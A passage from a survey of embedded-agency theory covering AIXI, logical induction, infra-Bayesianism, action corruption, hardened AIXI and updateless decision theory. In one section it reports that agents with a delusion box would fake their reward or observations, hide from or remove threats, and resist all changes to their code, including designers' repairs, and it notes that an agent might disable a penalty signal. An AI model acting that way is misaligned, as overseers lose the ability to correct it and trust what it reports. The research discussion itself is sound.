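Another reply is that an engineer who starts with the ideal and adds simplifying assumptions knows what to check when the system fails. This is a fair defence of a limited role for AIXI. Veness and colleagues could trace their agent's main weaknesses to their two simplifications, the narrow set of prediction rules and the short planning horizon. But the objection was about how to choose simplifications, and knowing which one caused a problem doesn't tell an engineer which to choose.

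The most important reply in the exchange appeals to reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses include agents as powerful as itself, so R is now in S. Under the right conditions, such agents also reach a Nash equilibrium with one another. Nostalgebraist had thought of reflective oracles as a topic in game theory and conceded that they were very relevant. But a theory can have consequences for agents as powerful as the one it describes without having any for weaker agents. Reflective AIXI explains why reflective AIXI is well designed, but it doesn't show whether a weaker agent, such as a real robot, is well designed.

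This distinction seems right to us. Hutter gives an example, though for a different purpose. He notes that AIXI could easily read messages encrypted with RSA, a widely used code, because it needs very little information to learn how to decrypt them. An ordinary computer would take a very long time to factor the key, but the theory of AIXI ignores computing time, so we can't use it to work out how a program with ten minutes should approach the problem, or whether it should try at all. Russell and Subramanian also suspected, though they admitted they hadn't proved it, that designs that choose perfectly when given unlimited time may be poor starting points for finding the best program on a real machine.

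### Logical induction

One way to get a theory for weaker agents is to define a standard that a computable reasoner can meet. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, did this for beliefs about mathematics. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50 percent. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs in polynomial time and can risk only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from its prices. (Polynomial time means that the work per day grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number.)

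Suppose a share in "this binary digit of π is 1" pays $1 if the claim is true, and a reasoner prices such shares at 60 cents for one remote digit after another. If half the digits are ones, a trader who sells the reasoner one share per digit earns an average of 10 cents a share. The trader makes about $100 after 1,000 digits, and its profit can grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore can't keep its price at 60 cents. Its prices must settle at about 50 cents on average, unless it finds a pattern in the digits.

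This single requirement implies, among other things, that logical inductors recognise patterns among provable statements before anyone has found the proofs, learn from experience in a very general way, and come to trust their own reasoning. They can also hold sensible beliefs about their own beliefs, because what they believe is a fact about a computation.

The main drawback is running time. Wyeth points out that the best methods of this kind take exponential time. *Logical Induction* (2016), the full account of the theory, compares the method with Solomonoff's uncomputable ideal rather than with algorithms for everyday use. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also points out that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and doesn't estimate how much computation a given task will need.

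Nostalgebraist's objection therefore applies here too, because the traders belong to a faster class of programs than the reasoner that has to withstand them. Here, though, the reasoner is at least computable. Logical induction also covers only beliefs, and turning them into good choices is a separate problem.

### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to choices. Their agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. Its hypotheses are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. To count as rational, the agent has to meet two conditions:

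- In the long run, its estimates don't exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in round t, option A gives a reward equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, and option B always gives 0.6. By round 100, the digit's position is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so the agent can't calculate it in time. One hypothesis is "take B and expect 0.6". Its prediction is always correct, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.6. Since the agent must not overestimate, its average reward must then also be at least 0.6. If it can't predict the digits better than chance, it has to take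 B almost every time.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses before each decision. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays what it promised and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 from the digits of π loses an average of 0.4 points each time it wins, and soon can't afford to bid. The agent also gives every hypothesis a small allowance, so that one with a bad record can bid again. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit over time, but the total the agent hands out in allowances per round shrinks towards zero.

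Another of their examples adds a safe option to the diagonal environment. Option 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Option 1 gives 1 if the agent's program chooses option 0 in this decision, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew all the relevant facts, including its own choice, and always took the better option would contradict itself. But the bounded agent can test the hypothesis "take option 0 and expect 0.5", which is always correct about the reward, so it learns to choose option 0 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues count only the rewards the agent receives. A more common standard would compare those rewards with the 1 point that option 1 supposedly offered, and by that standard the agent would keep falling half a point short.

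They also calculate how much computing time an agent needs to meet this standard. If each hypothesis may use time g(t) in round t, the agent can run in time g(t) · q(t), where q may grow arbitrarily slowly but must grow without limit. Except in trivial cases, it can't run in time g(t). In nostalgebraist's terms, R is still just outside S.

Even with that small gap, the agent can wait a very long time for a good hypothesis. Suppose q(t) is the base-2 logarithm of the base-2 logarithm of t. In round one trillion, q is about 5, so the agent has time for about five hypotheses that use their full time allowance. If the first good hypothesis is twentieth on the list, the agent will need about 2 to the power of a million rounds to reach it. A faster-growing q shortens the wait but requires more computation in each round.

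All the guarantees concern the long run, so the agent may behave foolishly for any finite number of rounds. It also aims only at the reward for the current decision and ignores the effect on later ones. Oesterheld and colleagues accept the first limit as unavoidable, and argue that there could be no theory of how best to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. Accepting this limit allows them to construct a general agent that meets their standard, whereas a bounded-optimal program is usually hard to find.

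The standard also barely constrains how two such agents will treat each other. In the prisoner's dilemma from the twin example, each player can guarantee itself 1 point per round by defecting. For any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than this, some pair of these agents will come arbitrarily close to it. They might always cooperate and get 2 points each per round, or both cooperate in only a tenth of the rounds and average 1.1.

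### Hypotheses that leave things out

In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Diffractor, a hypothesis can describe some features of the environment and leave the rest open, whereas an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. In the simplest version, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit the description. The agent rates each policy by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set.

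Suppose an agent has three options. The first gives 1 point if a bus is on time, the second always gives 0.6, and the third gives 1 point if a complicated program outputs 1. Under one hypothesis, the bus is on time with a probability of at least 0.7 and the second option gives 0.6, but the program's output is unspecified. The worst-case expected scores are then 0.7, 0.6 and 0, so the agent chooses the first option. The hypothesis can be true even if the program is far too large for the agent to simulate, or contains a copy of the agent.

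This weakens the realizability assumption. The agent needs only a true partial description of its world, not a complete and correct model, which an embedded agent has no room for. If the agent can learn its class of hypotheses, then over a long enough life it will do almost as well as if it had known from the start which description was true and had planned for the worst case. In the diagonal environment with a safe option, "option 0 yields 0.5" is a true and very short description, so the agent could use it to guarantee itself about half a point per round.

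The drawback is that the infra-Bayesian agent is cautious. Suppose it gives equal weight to the bus hypothesis and to a second one, on which the program outputs 1 with a probability of at least 0.9, the safe option still yields 0.6, and the bus could do anything. The bus is then worth 0.35, the safe option 0.6 and the bet on the program 0.45, so for a single decision the agent takes the safe option. An ordinary Bayesian who assigned a probability of one half wherever a hypothesis leaves the outcome open would value the three options, in the same order, at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, and would bet on the program. Over many rounds, the infra-Bayesian agent may find it worthwhile to explore. But its guarantee is weak if its only true hypotheses ensure very little reward.

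Partial hypotheses don't automatically make an agent fast either. It still has to compare policies, and now it also has to find the worst case for each one, so an efficient version needs a suitable class of hypotheses and a good algorithm. Wyeth nevertheless finds this approach more promising than assigning probabilities to unfinished calculations, because the goal is to invent algorithms with provably good properties. He worries that a superintelligence could have taken the same tinkering with algorithms much further than its human designers, so their theory might not describe it. The theory might then apply only to a system the designers had built themselves, and they would first have to develop the theory into a blueprint for it.

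## What goes wrong in agents designed as if they were separate

Rather than wait for a full theory of embedded agents, a designer could build an agent on the separate model and hope that it copes with having a body. Critics have predicted several ways this could fail. Most of the predictions concern AIXI, which nobody can run, but researchers have reproduced one of the failures in ordinary learning programs.

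### The anvil problem

Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI and its time-limited version, AIXItl, would eventually drop an anvil on their heads "just to see what happens". The Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem* traces this to AIXI's definition. When AIXI plans, it assumes it will take the best available action at every later step up to its horizon, including the steps after the anvil lands.

AIXI can represent something like death, because some of its environment programs stop sending percepts. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) treats the probability that no percept arrives as the agent's probability of dying. It proves that an agent maximising expected reward acts as if death led to a reward of 0 forever. If all rewards are between 0 and 1, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that is certain to kill it. If the designer subtracts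 1 from every reward, the same agent seeks death, because 0 is now the highest reward it can get. The subtraction would not change the agent's behaviour if its environments never stopped sending percepts.

An agent that has to learn its environment also has trouble estimating its risk of death, because it never observes its own death. Suppose AIXI gives equal weight to two environments that are identical except that one carries a 10 percent risk of death at each step. Every step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.9. After 20 steps they are about 0.12 to 1, and after 50 steps about 0.005 to 1. Martin and colleagues prove that as long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk from the actions it takes falls towards zero, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal.

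So AIXI could avoid the anvil if it learned enough about anvils before lifting one. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) doubts that it could learn the right lesson. He argues that a program that stops represents the end of everything, rather than a world that continues without AIXI. But he concedes that if AIXI eventually forms a concept of death, his criticism is "very wrong".

One commenter argued that AIXI wouldn't learn about death even by watching the destruction of an identical twin. Its own inputs would continue, so the accident would be just one more observation. Another commenter answered by imagining several AIXItls in a room with cameras and mirrors, where they can read one another's inputs. If an anvil fell on one of them, the others would see its inputs turn to garbage and might conclude that they should avoid anvils. The second commenter seems right to us, because agents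 constantly use some observations to predict others. AIXItl can't simulate a complete copy of itself, but it doesn't need to, because the rule "machines like these stop working when something crushes them" is short and would fit what the survivors saw.

### The Heating Up game

Soares designed the Heating Up game to show that the separate model can't describe some situations. A box contains ten prizes. Action P takes one prize and earns 1 point. Action X cracks the box open and earns 10, but working out how to do X requires an extremely long calculation. If a thermometer on the box detects too much heat from the agent, the box destroys the prizes and the agent gets nothing. In the separate model, the agent affects the environment only through its actions, so Soares concludes that no environment in the Legg–Hutter score can reproduce the game.

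Wyeth doesn't think this is a good example. If an agent controls which calculations its hardware runs, it will learn what usually happens after long ones. Suppose "start the search for X" is one of its actions, and 95 percent of similar past searches set off a thermometer. Searching is then worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, so the agent takes P instead. It would search if the risk were below 90 percent. Wyeth thinks the game is somewhat unfair to an agent that can't control its calculations, though even that agent could learn to predict that it will overheat.

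Wyeth answers by moving the boundary between the agent and its environment, so that starting a calculation counts as an action and the processor's temperature is part of the environment. This is a sensible way to build a robot and removes most of the practical worry. Soares's formal point still holds, because two programs with the same outputs get the same Legg–Hutter score even if one runs much hotter.

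### When the body does something else

Wyeth suggests a harder version, in which the heat disrupts the agent's hardware and makes it take actions it didn't choose. This is *action corruption*. In a simpler example from Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation can flip bits in its processor.

Suppose the robot can cross a radioactive room, which pays 10 points, or take a detour, which pays 4. In the room, there is a 0.3 probability that radiation flips a command and the robot knocks over a barrel of waste, which costs 50 points. A planner that trusts its own actions expects 10 points from crossing. The true value is

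0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8

Crossing is better than the detour only if the probability of a flip is below 0.1.

Experience may not correct the planner. If its record lists what its body did, a bad trip appears as "knocked over the barrel, lost 50 points", which fits the hypothesis that moving forward is safe and knocking over barrels loses points. The planner doesn't intend to knock over a barrel next time, so it still expects 10 points. Over 100 trips it expects to gain 1,000 points but loses 800 on average, while the detour would have earned 400.

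Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found the same mistake in *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each situation by assuming that the agent will choose the best action next. In the example, it would value entering the room at 10, the better of the two possible outcomes. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning learns the policy that would be best if nothing altered its actions, provided it keeps trying every action in every situation.

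Some other algorithms take altered actions into account. A version of Sarsa uses the action that the body actually took next, so its estimate for entering the room would approach −8. *Evolution strategies* also account for altered actions, because they try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward.

Langlois and Everitt tested these algorithms in a small grid world with a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking it gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. After 100 million training steps, the Q-learning agent headed for the whisky, while the agents trained with this version of Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it. To make the task easier to learn, they had shrunk the grid and biased the random moves away from the goal.

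*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) extends their model to drones whose supervisors sometimes take control, by adding a rule for when the supervisor hands control back.

A designer can also keep Q-learning but record the action the agent selected instead of the one its body carried out. A bad trip is then recorded as "moved forward, lost 50 points", so the risk counts toward the value Q-learning learns for moving forward. This works only if the interference depends on the selected action and the situation, not on the rest of the agent's policy.

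### Hardened AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter apply a similar idea to AIXI, but their agent doesn't need a record of what it selected. *Hardened AIXI*, named after the practice of protecting electronics against radiation, recalculates its past choices at every step. It works out what AIXI would have done at the first step, then at the second, given that choice and the percept that followed, and so on. It then plans as if it had taken those actions, and treats any difference between them and what its body did as outside interference.

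After a bad trip through the radioactive room, hardened AIXI concludes that it chose to move forward and lost 50 points. That rules out every program in which moving forward through the room is always safe. Programs that include a 30 percent risk soon gain most of the weight, and the robot starts taking the detour.

To state Wyeth's theorem, let μ be the environment, and let f give the probability that the body carries out action a′ when the agent selects action a. This probability can depend on the history. Let μ_f be a new environment that receives the selected action, lets f alter it, and passes the result to μ. If H is hardened AIXI and f∘H is the same agent with its actions altered by f, then

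P(e₁…eₜ | f∘H, μ) = P(e₁…eₜ | AIXI, μ_f)

and therefore

V(f∘H, μ) = V(AIXI, μ_f)

Hardened AIXI under interference has the same chance of receiving any sequence of percepts, and the same expected reward, as an undisturbed AIXI in a world whose rules include the interference. This is because hardened AIXI's choices depend only on its percepts, so the same percepts lead to the same selected actions in both cases. Adding up the probabilities of all the actions that f might have substituted then gives the definition of μ_f.

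If μ and f are computable, μ_f is one of AIXI's hypotheses, so AIXI's usual guarantees apply. But hardened AIXI, like AIXI itself, can hold dogmatic beliefs or destroy itself before it has learned enough.

The theorem also covers only altered actions. Hardened AIXI needs an intact memory of its percepts and has to recalculate its choices correctly, and an anvil could damage both its memory and its ability to calculate. *The Problem with AIXI* makes the related criticism that AIXI won't doubt its memories even if it predicts the output of a sensor pointed at its own memory cells.

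The argument that the agent would avoid the anvil is informal. Suppose that before the agent gets powerful motors, engineers teach it about the world and interfere harmlessly with its processor. The agent learns that this interference follows the laws of physics. The simplest extrapolation is that crushing the processor would corrupt all the agent's later actions, so the agent avoids the anvil without ever representing its choices as physical events.

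A real machine could only approximate AIXI's choices. If it recalculated its old choices on a faster processor, it might get different answers even though nothing had interfered with the old ones. It might then treat its own earlier mistakes as corruption and conclude that more computing power reduces corruption. Wyeth hasn't been able to prove whether this would happen. He is also unsure whether hardened AIXI could realise that it is part of the universe just by learning about computers, without experiencing any interference.

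### Agents that can fake their inputs

An agent can also interfere with its own percepts. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) studies agents with a *delusion box*, which sits between the agent and the rest of the world and can replace any observation with whatever the agent programs it to show. In a second stage, the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can die.

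| Agent | Values | With a delusion box | If the environment can also rewrite its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward signal | Sets its reward to the maximum | Acts like an agent that only wants to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal | Fakes those observations | May look for a safe place to use the box |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Feeds itself a predictable sequence | Wants to survive, but watching for danger causes prediction errors |
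| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Doesn't use the box consistently | Protects itself but keeps investigating |

Ring and Orseau calculate that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box once the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is its expected reward without the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is 2/3. The goal-seeking agent's threshold can be much lower, because it prefers to reach its goal quickly. If faking success takes 2 steps and real success takes 10, the threshold is 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4 percent.

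The reinforcement-learning agent can use the delusion box to change its reward and still see everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can't see danger while they use the box. They therefore have a reason to hide, remove threats or negotiate before they start using it.

Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not theorems, although they give proofs where they can. Their claim that the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like a survival agent covers a special case in which the agent already knows its environment, and the environment can change the agent's code only by replacing it with a program that can't collect high rewards.

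Unlike AIXI, their agents also receive their own current code in each percept, so they can see when something has changed it. This addresses the anvil problem but creates another, because an agent that understands how changes to its code would affect its rewards may resist all such changes, including repairs by its designers.

Ring and Orseau suggest that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI, since only this agent behaves as its designers intended. But a robot that seeks only knowledge has no reason to do a job such as cleaning up a nuclear site, which weakens their recommendation. Bill Hibbard suggests defining utility over the agent's model of the environment instead of its percepts. If the model includes the delusion box, the agent will predict that faking an observation doesn't change the world.

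### Pain and parents

Hutter expects AIXI to avoid the anvil much as people who believed in immaterial souls mostly did, but it is again unclear how much of their caution came from pain. People who can't feel pain sometimes blind themselves by poking their eyes, jump off roofs to impress friends, or walk on an injured foot until they lose the leg to infection. Many of them presumably know that bodies are fragile, so understanding alone doesn't seem to protect people enough.

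But pain can't be the whole explanation, because, as Bensinger points out, people form fairly accurate beliefs about how unfamiliar drugs, foods and injuries will affect their minds, and act on them. Supervision also matters. One commenter wrote that his children would have been maimed or killed long ago if their parents hadn't taken precautions and watched them. Pain and supervision keep children alive long enough to learn about such dangers, and Bensinger asks whether AIXI would ever learn about them.

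A designer can imitate pain by reducing the reward whenever the agent is about to damage itself. *The Problem with AIXI* discusses Hutter's suggestion that a person could watch the agent and control its reward with a button. Punishing the agent after the anvil lands would be too late, so the person has to lower the reward as the agent lifts the anvil. Wyeth's robot would stay out of the radioactive room if entering carried a penalty of more than 6 points. But if engineers then install a shield that cuts the risk of a flip to 1 percent, crossing is worth 9.4 points. The penalty still makes the robot take the detour, so it loses 5.4 points per trip until someone removes the penalty. The agent might also learn to disable the penalty signal, as in Ring and Orseau's model.

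Supervised early learning lets an agent discover dangers while its mistakes do little harm. In the real room, the robot would score 120 points less on average from ten crossings than from ten detours. In a training room with empty barrels, it could learn how often its commands flip while losing almost no points. However, this helps only if the agent can represent what it is meant to learn. A planner that attributes the flips to its own past choices will learn little from the training room, while hardened AIXI will learn the risk.

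### Learning what one's own resources are worth

An agent has to evaluate upgrades to its hardware as well as damage. If its computing power is limited, it should be able to judge whether more would be worth having, but it can't simulate what it would do with a faster processor. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), Hibbard proposes that the agent learn the value of more computing power from its own record.

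For each past action, Hibbard's agent calculates how well things went afterwards:

value = (u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ₋₁) / (1 − γⁿ)

The u's are the utilities of the n steps since the action, and γ is the discount factor. The denominator corrects for some actions having had less time to produce utility. If γ is 0.5 and the utilities are 1, 0 and 1, the value is 1.25/0.875, or about 1.43 out of a possible 2.

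The agent adds these values to its history as if they were observations. It looks for a simple program that explains the expanded history, uses that program to predict the value of each possible next action, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. If its results have improved each time it added memory, it can learn to expect an improvement from adding more. Hibbard compares this to chess programs, whose ratings rise with search depth regularly enough that people can estimate the strength of an improved program before building it.

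The method also handles damage. Ten crossings of the radioactive room with three flips would have an average payoff of −8, so the agent could learn to avoid the room without knowing about radiation. It still has to survive the crossings, and its predictions may fail when a hardware change is much larger than any it has experienced. The resources needed to find the best explanatory program also grow exponentially with the length of the history, so a real agent would have to approximate. Hibbard defines the agent but doesn't test it or prove that it performs well.

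Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that a similar design can work, at least with unlimited computing power. Their agent, AIQI, also predicts the total reward that will follow each action, without simulating its environment. At each step it acts at random with a small fixed probability. If its hypotheses include the true pattern of its future rewards, then suitable settings bring its long-run performance as close as desired to the best possible. The proof doesn't cover agents that add to their own resources.

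### How far ahead to plan

Self-reflective AIXI plans only its next action and predicts its later ones. It can therefore learn, without recalculating its past choices, that its commands tend to go wrong in a radioactive room. Wyeth argues that it will learn the right values if, among other assumptions, the interference always leaves every action some minimum chance of happening.

Self-reflective AIXI deals less well with systematic interference. If a wiring fault always swaps left and right, hardened AIXI can learn to select "left" in order to go right. Self-reflective AIXI keeps selecting "right", because it chooses the action that should result after the interference. Wyeth considers this reasonable, since a decision theory should identify the best action for an agent that is in control.

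The more serious problem is that an agent may distrust itself without good reason, as in the example of the two islands. If the robot wrongly believes that a shielded room still flips 30 percent of its commands, it will keep taking the detour and never discover its mistake. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that planning any fixed number of steps ahead leaves a similar risk.

Kim and Lee nevertheless state that their methods show Self-AIXI, the one-step planner from Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues' *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), to be nearly optimal in the long run, without the assumption about its behaviour after unusual actions. Random exploration probably explains the difference, because an agent that sometimes jumps into the water by accident can discover that it swims. But exploration is also a form of action corruption, and one random step near a cliff could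 destroy the robot. If the robot chooses randomly between two commands 2 percent of the time, it knocks over the barrel in an extra 1 percent of crossings and loses an average of 0.6 points per trip.

The evidence for these design choices varies a lot.

| Design choice | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Keep rewards above zero, so that death is the worst outcome | Proof for agents that know their environment |
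| Penalise actions that lead to damage | Argument, based partly on human pain |
| Supervise early learning | Argument, based partly on how children learn |
| Learn from the actions the body carried out | Proof that Sarsa learns the right values if a stable solution exists, and experiments in small grid worlds |
| Recalculate past choices | Proof for altered actions, but only an argument for the anvil |
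| Learn the value of one's own resources | Argument |
| Plan one step and predict the rest | Proofs of success under strong assumptions, and of failure without them |
| Seek knowledge instead of reward | Argument |

### Agents built on foundation models

Many current AI agents use *foundation models*, large neural networks that learn to predict the next item in a sequence. The item can be an observation or one of the agent's own actions. Meulemans and colleagues therefore compare these models to their embedded agents, which also predict both observations and actions. They compare agents that plan a few steps ahead to MuZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and searches a limited number of moves ahead.

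Meulemans and colleagues see the main difference between their ideal agent and a foundation model in how each learns. The ideal agent starts with a prior over all possible universes and updates it exactly, using one unbroken life history. A foundation model adjusts its weights on batches of separate episodes, then learns more from its current context. Some theoretical work suggests that this kind of training approximates Bayesian inference, but Meulemans and colleagues consider it an open problem to train a network that reliably predicts like a Bayesian who prefers simple explanations, especially when the future differs from the past.

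Developers also tend to use the predictive model only as a starting point, then use reinforcement learning to train the agent to repeat what worked before, instead of having it plan with predictions of its own future behaviour. The proofs by Meulemans and colleagues cover only agents that plan with their predictive model, not agents that reason in words before acting, as many language models do.

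Joint prediction gives a foundation model an advantage over AIXI on the problem of self-damage, because the model could learn that its own actions sometimes go wrong. It will have little to learn from if its training data rarely show failures of the agent's own hardware, or don't distinguish a mistaken choice from a corrupted command.

Meulemans and colleagues also warn that joint prediction could make dogmatic beliefs worse. An agent that predicts its own behaviour may treat any departure from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. A robot that has always taken the detour might see crossing the room as a sign that something is wrong with it, and so never test whether the new shield works.

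## How an agent can compare actions when its own action is a fact about the world

Like the robot that never tests its new shield, an agent can get stuck with a bad choice even if it knows its world completely and makes no logical errors. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with the *five-and-ten problem*, in which an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill.

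Suppose the agent knows its own program well enough to work out that it will take the 5. To evaluate the 10, it needs the probability of each outcome given that it takes the 10:

P(outcome | take 10) = P(outcome and take 10) / P(take 10) = 0/0

This has no value, so the agent has nothing to compare with the 5. AIXI avoids the problem because its hypotheses take the action as an input.

### A valid proof that the ten is worth nothing

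An agent could try to reason with proofs instead of probabilities. Let A be the agent's program and U the universe's. Each can refer to the other's code, and A can refer to its own through a standard programming trick called quining.

```
U():  give back whatever A() gives, 5 or 10

A():  look for proofs of statements of the form
        "A() = 5 implies U() = x, and A() = 10 implies U() = y"
      if one turns up with x greater than y, take the 5
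      if time runs out first, take the 10
```

The agent takes the 10 unless it can prove that the 5 pays more. Surprisingly, such a proof exists, and an agent that searches long enough will find it.

The reason is Löb's theorem. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If we add the assumption that P is false, the enlarged system can prove that the original one doesn't prove P, which amounts to proving that the enlarged system is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so assuming that P is false leads to a contradiction, and the original system can prove P.

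Now let P be the statement "A() = 5 implies U() = 5, and A() = 10 implies U() = 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent's search finds it, or finds another proof that favours the 5 first, and the agent takes the 5.
2. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the 10. In logic, "X implies Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is also true.
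4. So if P has a proof, P is true. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on the code of A and U, so the agent's proof system can go through them too.
5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
6. The agent finds a proof that favours the 5, and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Every step is valid and the conclusion is true, but "A() = 10 implies U() = 10" is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10. The mistake is to treat such statements as information about what the 10 would have been worth. More thinking leads to a worse outcome here, since an agent with less time would have missed the proof and taken the 10.

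The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument uses "the agent proves P" to mean both that a proof exists in the agent's logical system and that the agent's search finds one. A proof may exist that the search never reaches, so the criticism is fair to step 1 as it stands. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length fixes the problem, provided the limit is high enough.

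Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the 10 the default. A more even-handed agent could search for proofs of what each action leads to, starting with the shortest, and take whichever action is better according to the first proof it finds. It would take the 10 here, because a proof that works through U's code is short. But if someone rewrote U to do the same thing with more complicated code, the shortest proof could be a spurious one that bypassed that code.

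### Making the proof search safer

Vladimir Slepnev's early proof-based agents have this flaw. For each action, they look for a proof that the action leads to a particular utility, and they take the action with the highest utility. A note from MIRI contrasts them with a design by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff for agents that build successors. That design considers only the consequences of the action the agent actually takes, so it never relies on a statement about an action the agent rejects.

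Another repair is the *chicken rule*, under which an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes it. Suppose there were a spurious proof that taking the 10 leads to 0. U's code implies that taking the 10 leads to 10, so combining the two gives a proof that the agent doesn't take the 10. If the agent searches far enough to find this second proof, it takes the 10, which makes the proof's conclusion false. A sound proof system therefore contains no such spurious proof within the agent's reach.

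The rule works well for one agent in a world it can analyse. *Modal UDT*, a version of the proof-based approach, uses a logic of provability in which a program can decide every question. In the comments on *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, one participant calls it "single player only". Two such reasoners could not predict each other, and neither could prove enough about the results of its actions to choose. Another participant hoped that a good theory for one agent would be enough for games too.

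### A decision as a mathematical fact

Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no computer, however it is built, will find a counterexample to it. Dai argues that a decision algorithm's output on a given input is likewise a mathematical fact, with consequences wherever something runs the algorithm. An agent can therefore ask what would follow from each output its algorithm might give.

Dai set out this idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its source code S and to a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm has to choose an output string Y. The proposal became *updateless decision theory*, or UDT. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states a later version formally. Before looking at its input, the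 algorithm considers every map f from possible inputs to outputs and calculates

EU(f) = Σ(E) M(f, E) · U(E)

Here E is a possible course of events, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm implements f. The algorithm finds the map f* with the highest expected utility. When its actual input X arrives, it outputs f*(X).

A card game from *Embedded Agency* shows why the order matters. Alice gets a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by being honest, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks. Alice can get either of two cards and can show it or not, so there are four maps from cards to actions.

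| With a low card | With a high card | Loss if low | Loss if high | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | Hide | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show | Show | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show | Hide | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Hide | Show | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

If Alice decides after seeing a low card, showing it saves her 25 cents. But Bob knows that she reasons this way, so when she hides a card he concludes that it is high. An updateless Alice chooses the policy of always hiding her card, and follows it even when the card is low.

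The drawback is that every choice depends on the beliefs the algorithm has before it sees any input. Demski and Garrabrant note that the earlier self has to foresee every possible situation, which an embedded agent is too small to do. An agent that sticks to its earliest plan keeps acting on the mistakes behind it, which could include mistakes in mathematics.

### Does UDT already solve the problem?

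In 2014, while Bensinger was publishing his posts on naturalized induction, Dai suggested that UDT might already have solved the problem they described. Bensinger wanted special bridge hypotheses to link an agent's experiences to physics. Dai replied that any general reasoner must already handle uncertainty about whether a physical object is running a given computation, such as a search for counterexamples to Fermat's theorem. An agent could use the same ability to find out which objects depend on its own decision algorithm, so it would not need bridge hypotheses designed for agents.

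Another participant explained how a UDT agent would deal with the anvil. The agent searches its models of possible universes for structures that depend on its output. It would predict that dropping the anvil destroys some of those structures, and with ordinary preferences it would not drop it. It would also notice that building a faster copy of itself gives its future outputs more influence.

Yudkowsky accepted that UDT might answer part of the question of bridges, but said it leaves open which prior over universes to use, how to find the processes in them that are equivalent to oneself, how to reason with a map smaller than the territory, and how an agent made of parts should modify itself. Dai agreed that the prior was unsolved. He thought that much of the rest might follow from a good theory of logical uncertainty, and that reducing one problem to another that needs solving anyway counts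 as solving it. Yudkowsky replied that he doesn't use "solved" that way, and that UDT had reduced one aspect of one aspect of a large problem to an unsolved problem.

They also disagreed about sensors. Dai saw no difficulty, because a pre-processor could turn any sensory data into a string for UDT to use. Yudkowsky asked what happens when the agent adds a sensor. Suppose its input is one byte from a light meter, and its map has 256 entries. Adding a second byte from a microphone makes 65,536 inputs possible, and the old map covers none of them. The agent could treat the upgrade as building a successor, but it would then have to trust that successor, which brings back the problems with Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky found it more natural for an agent to learn which events in its memory to treat as observations.

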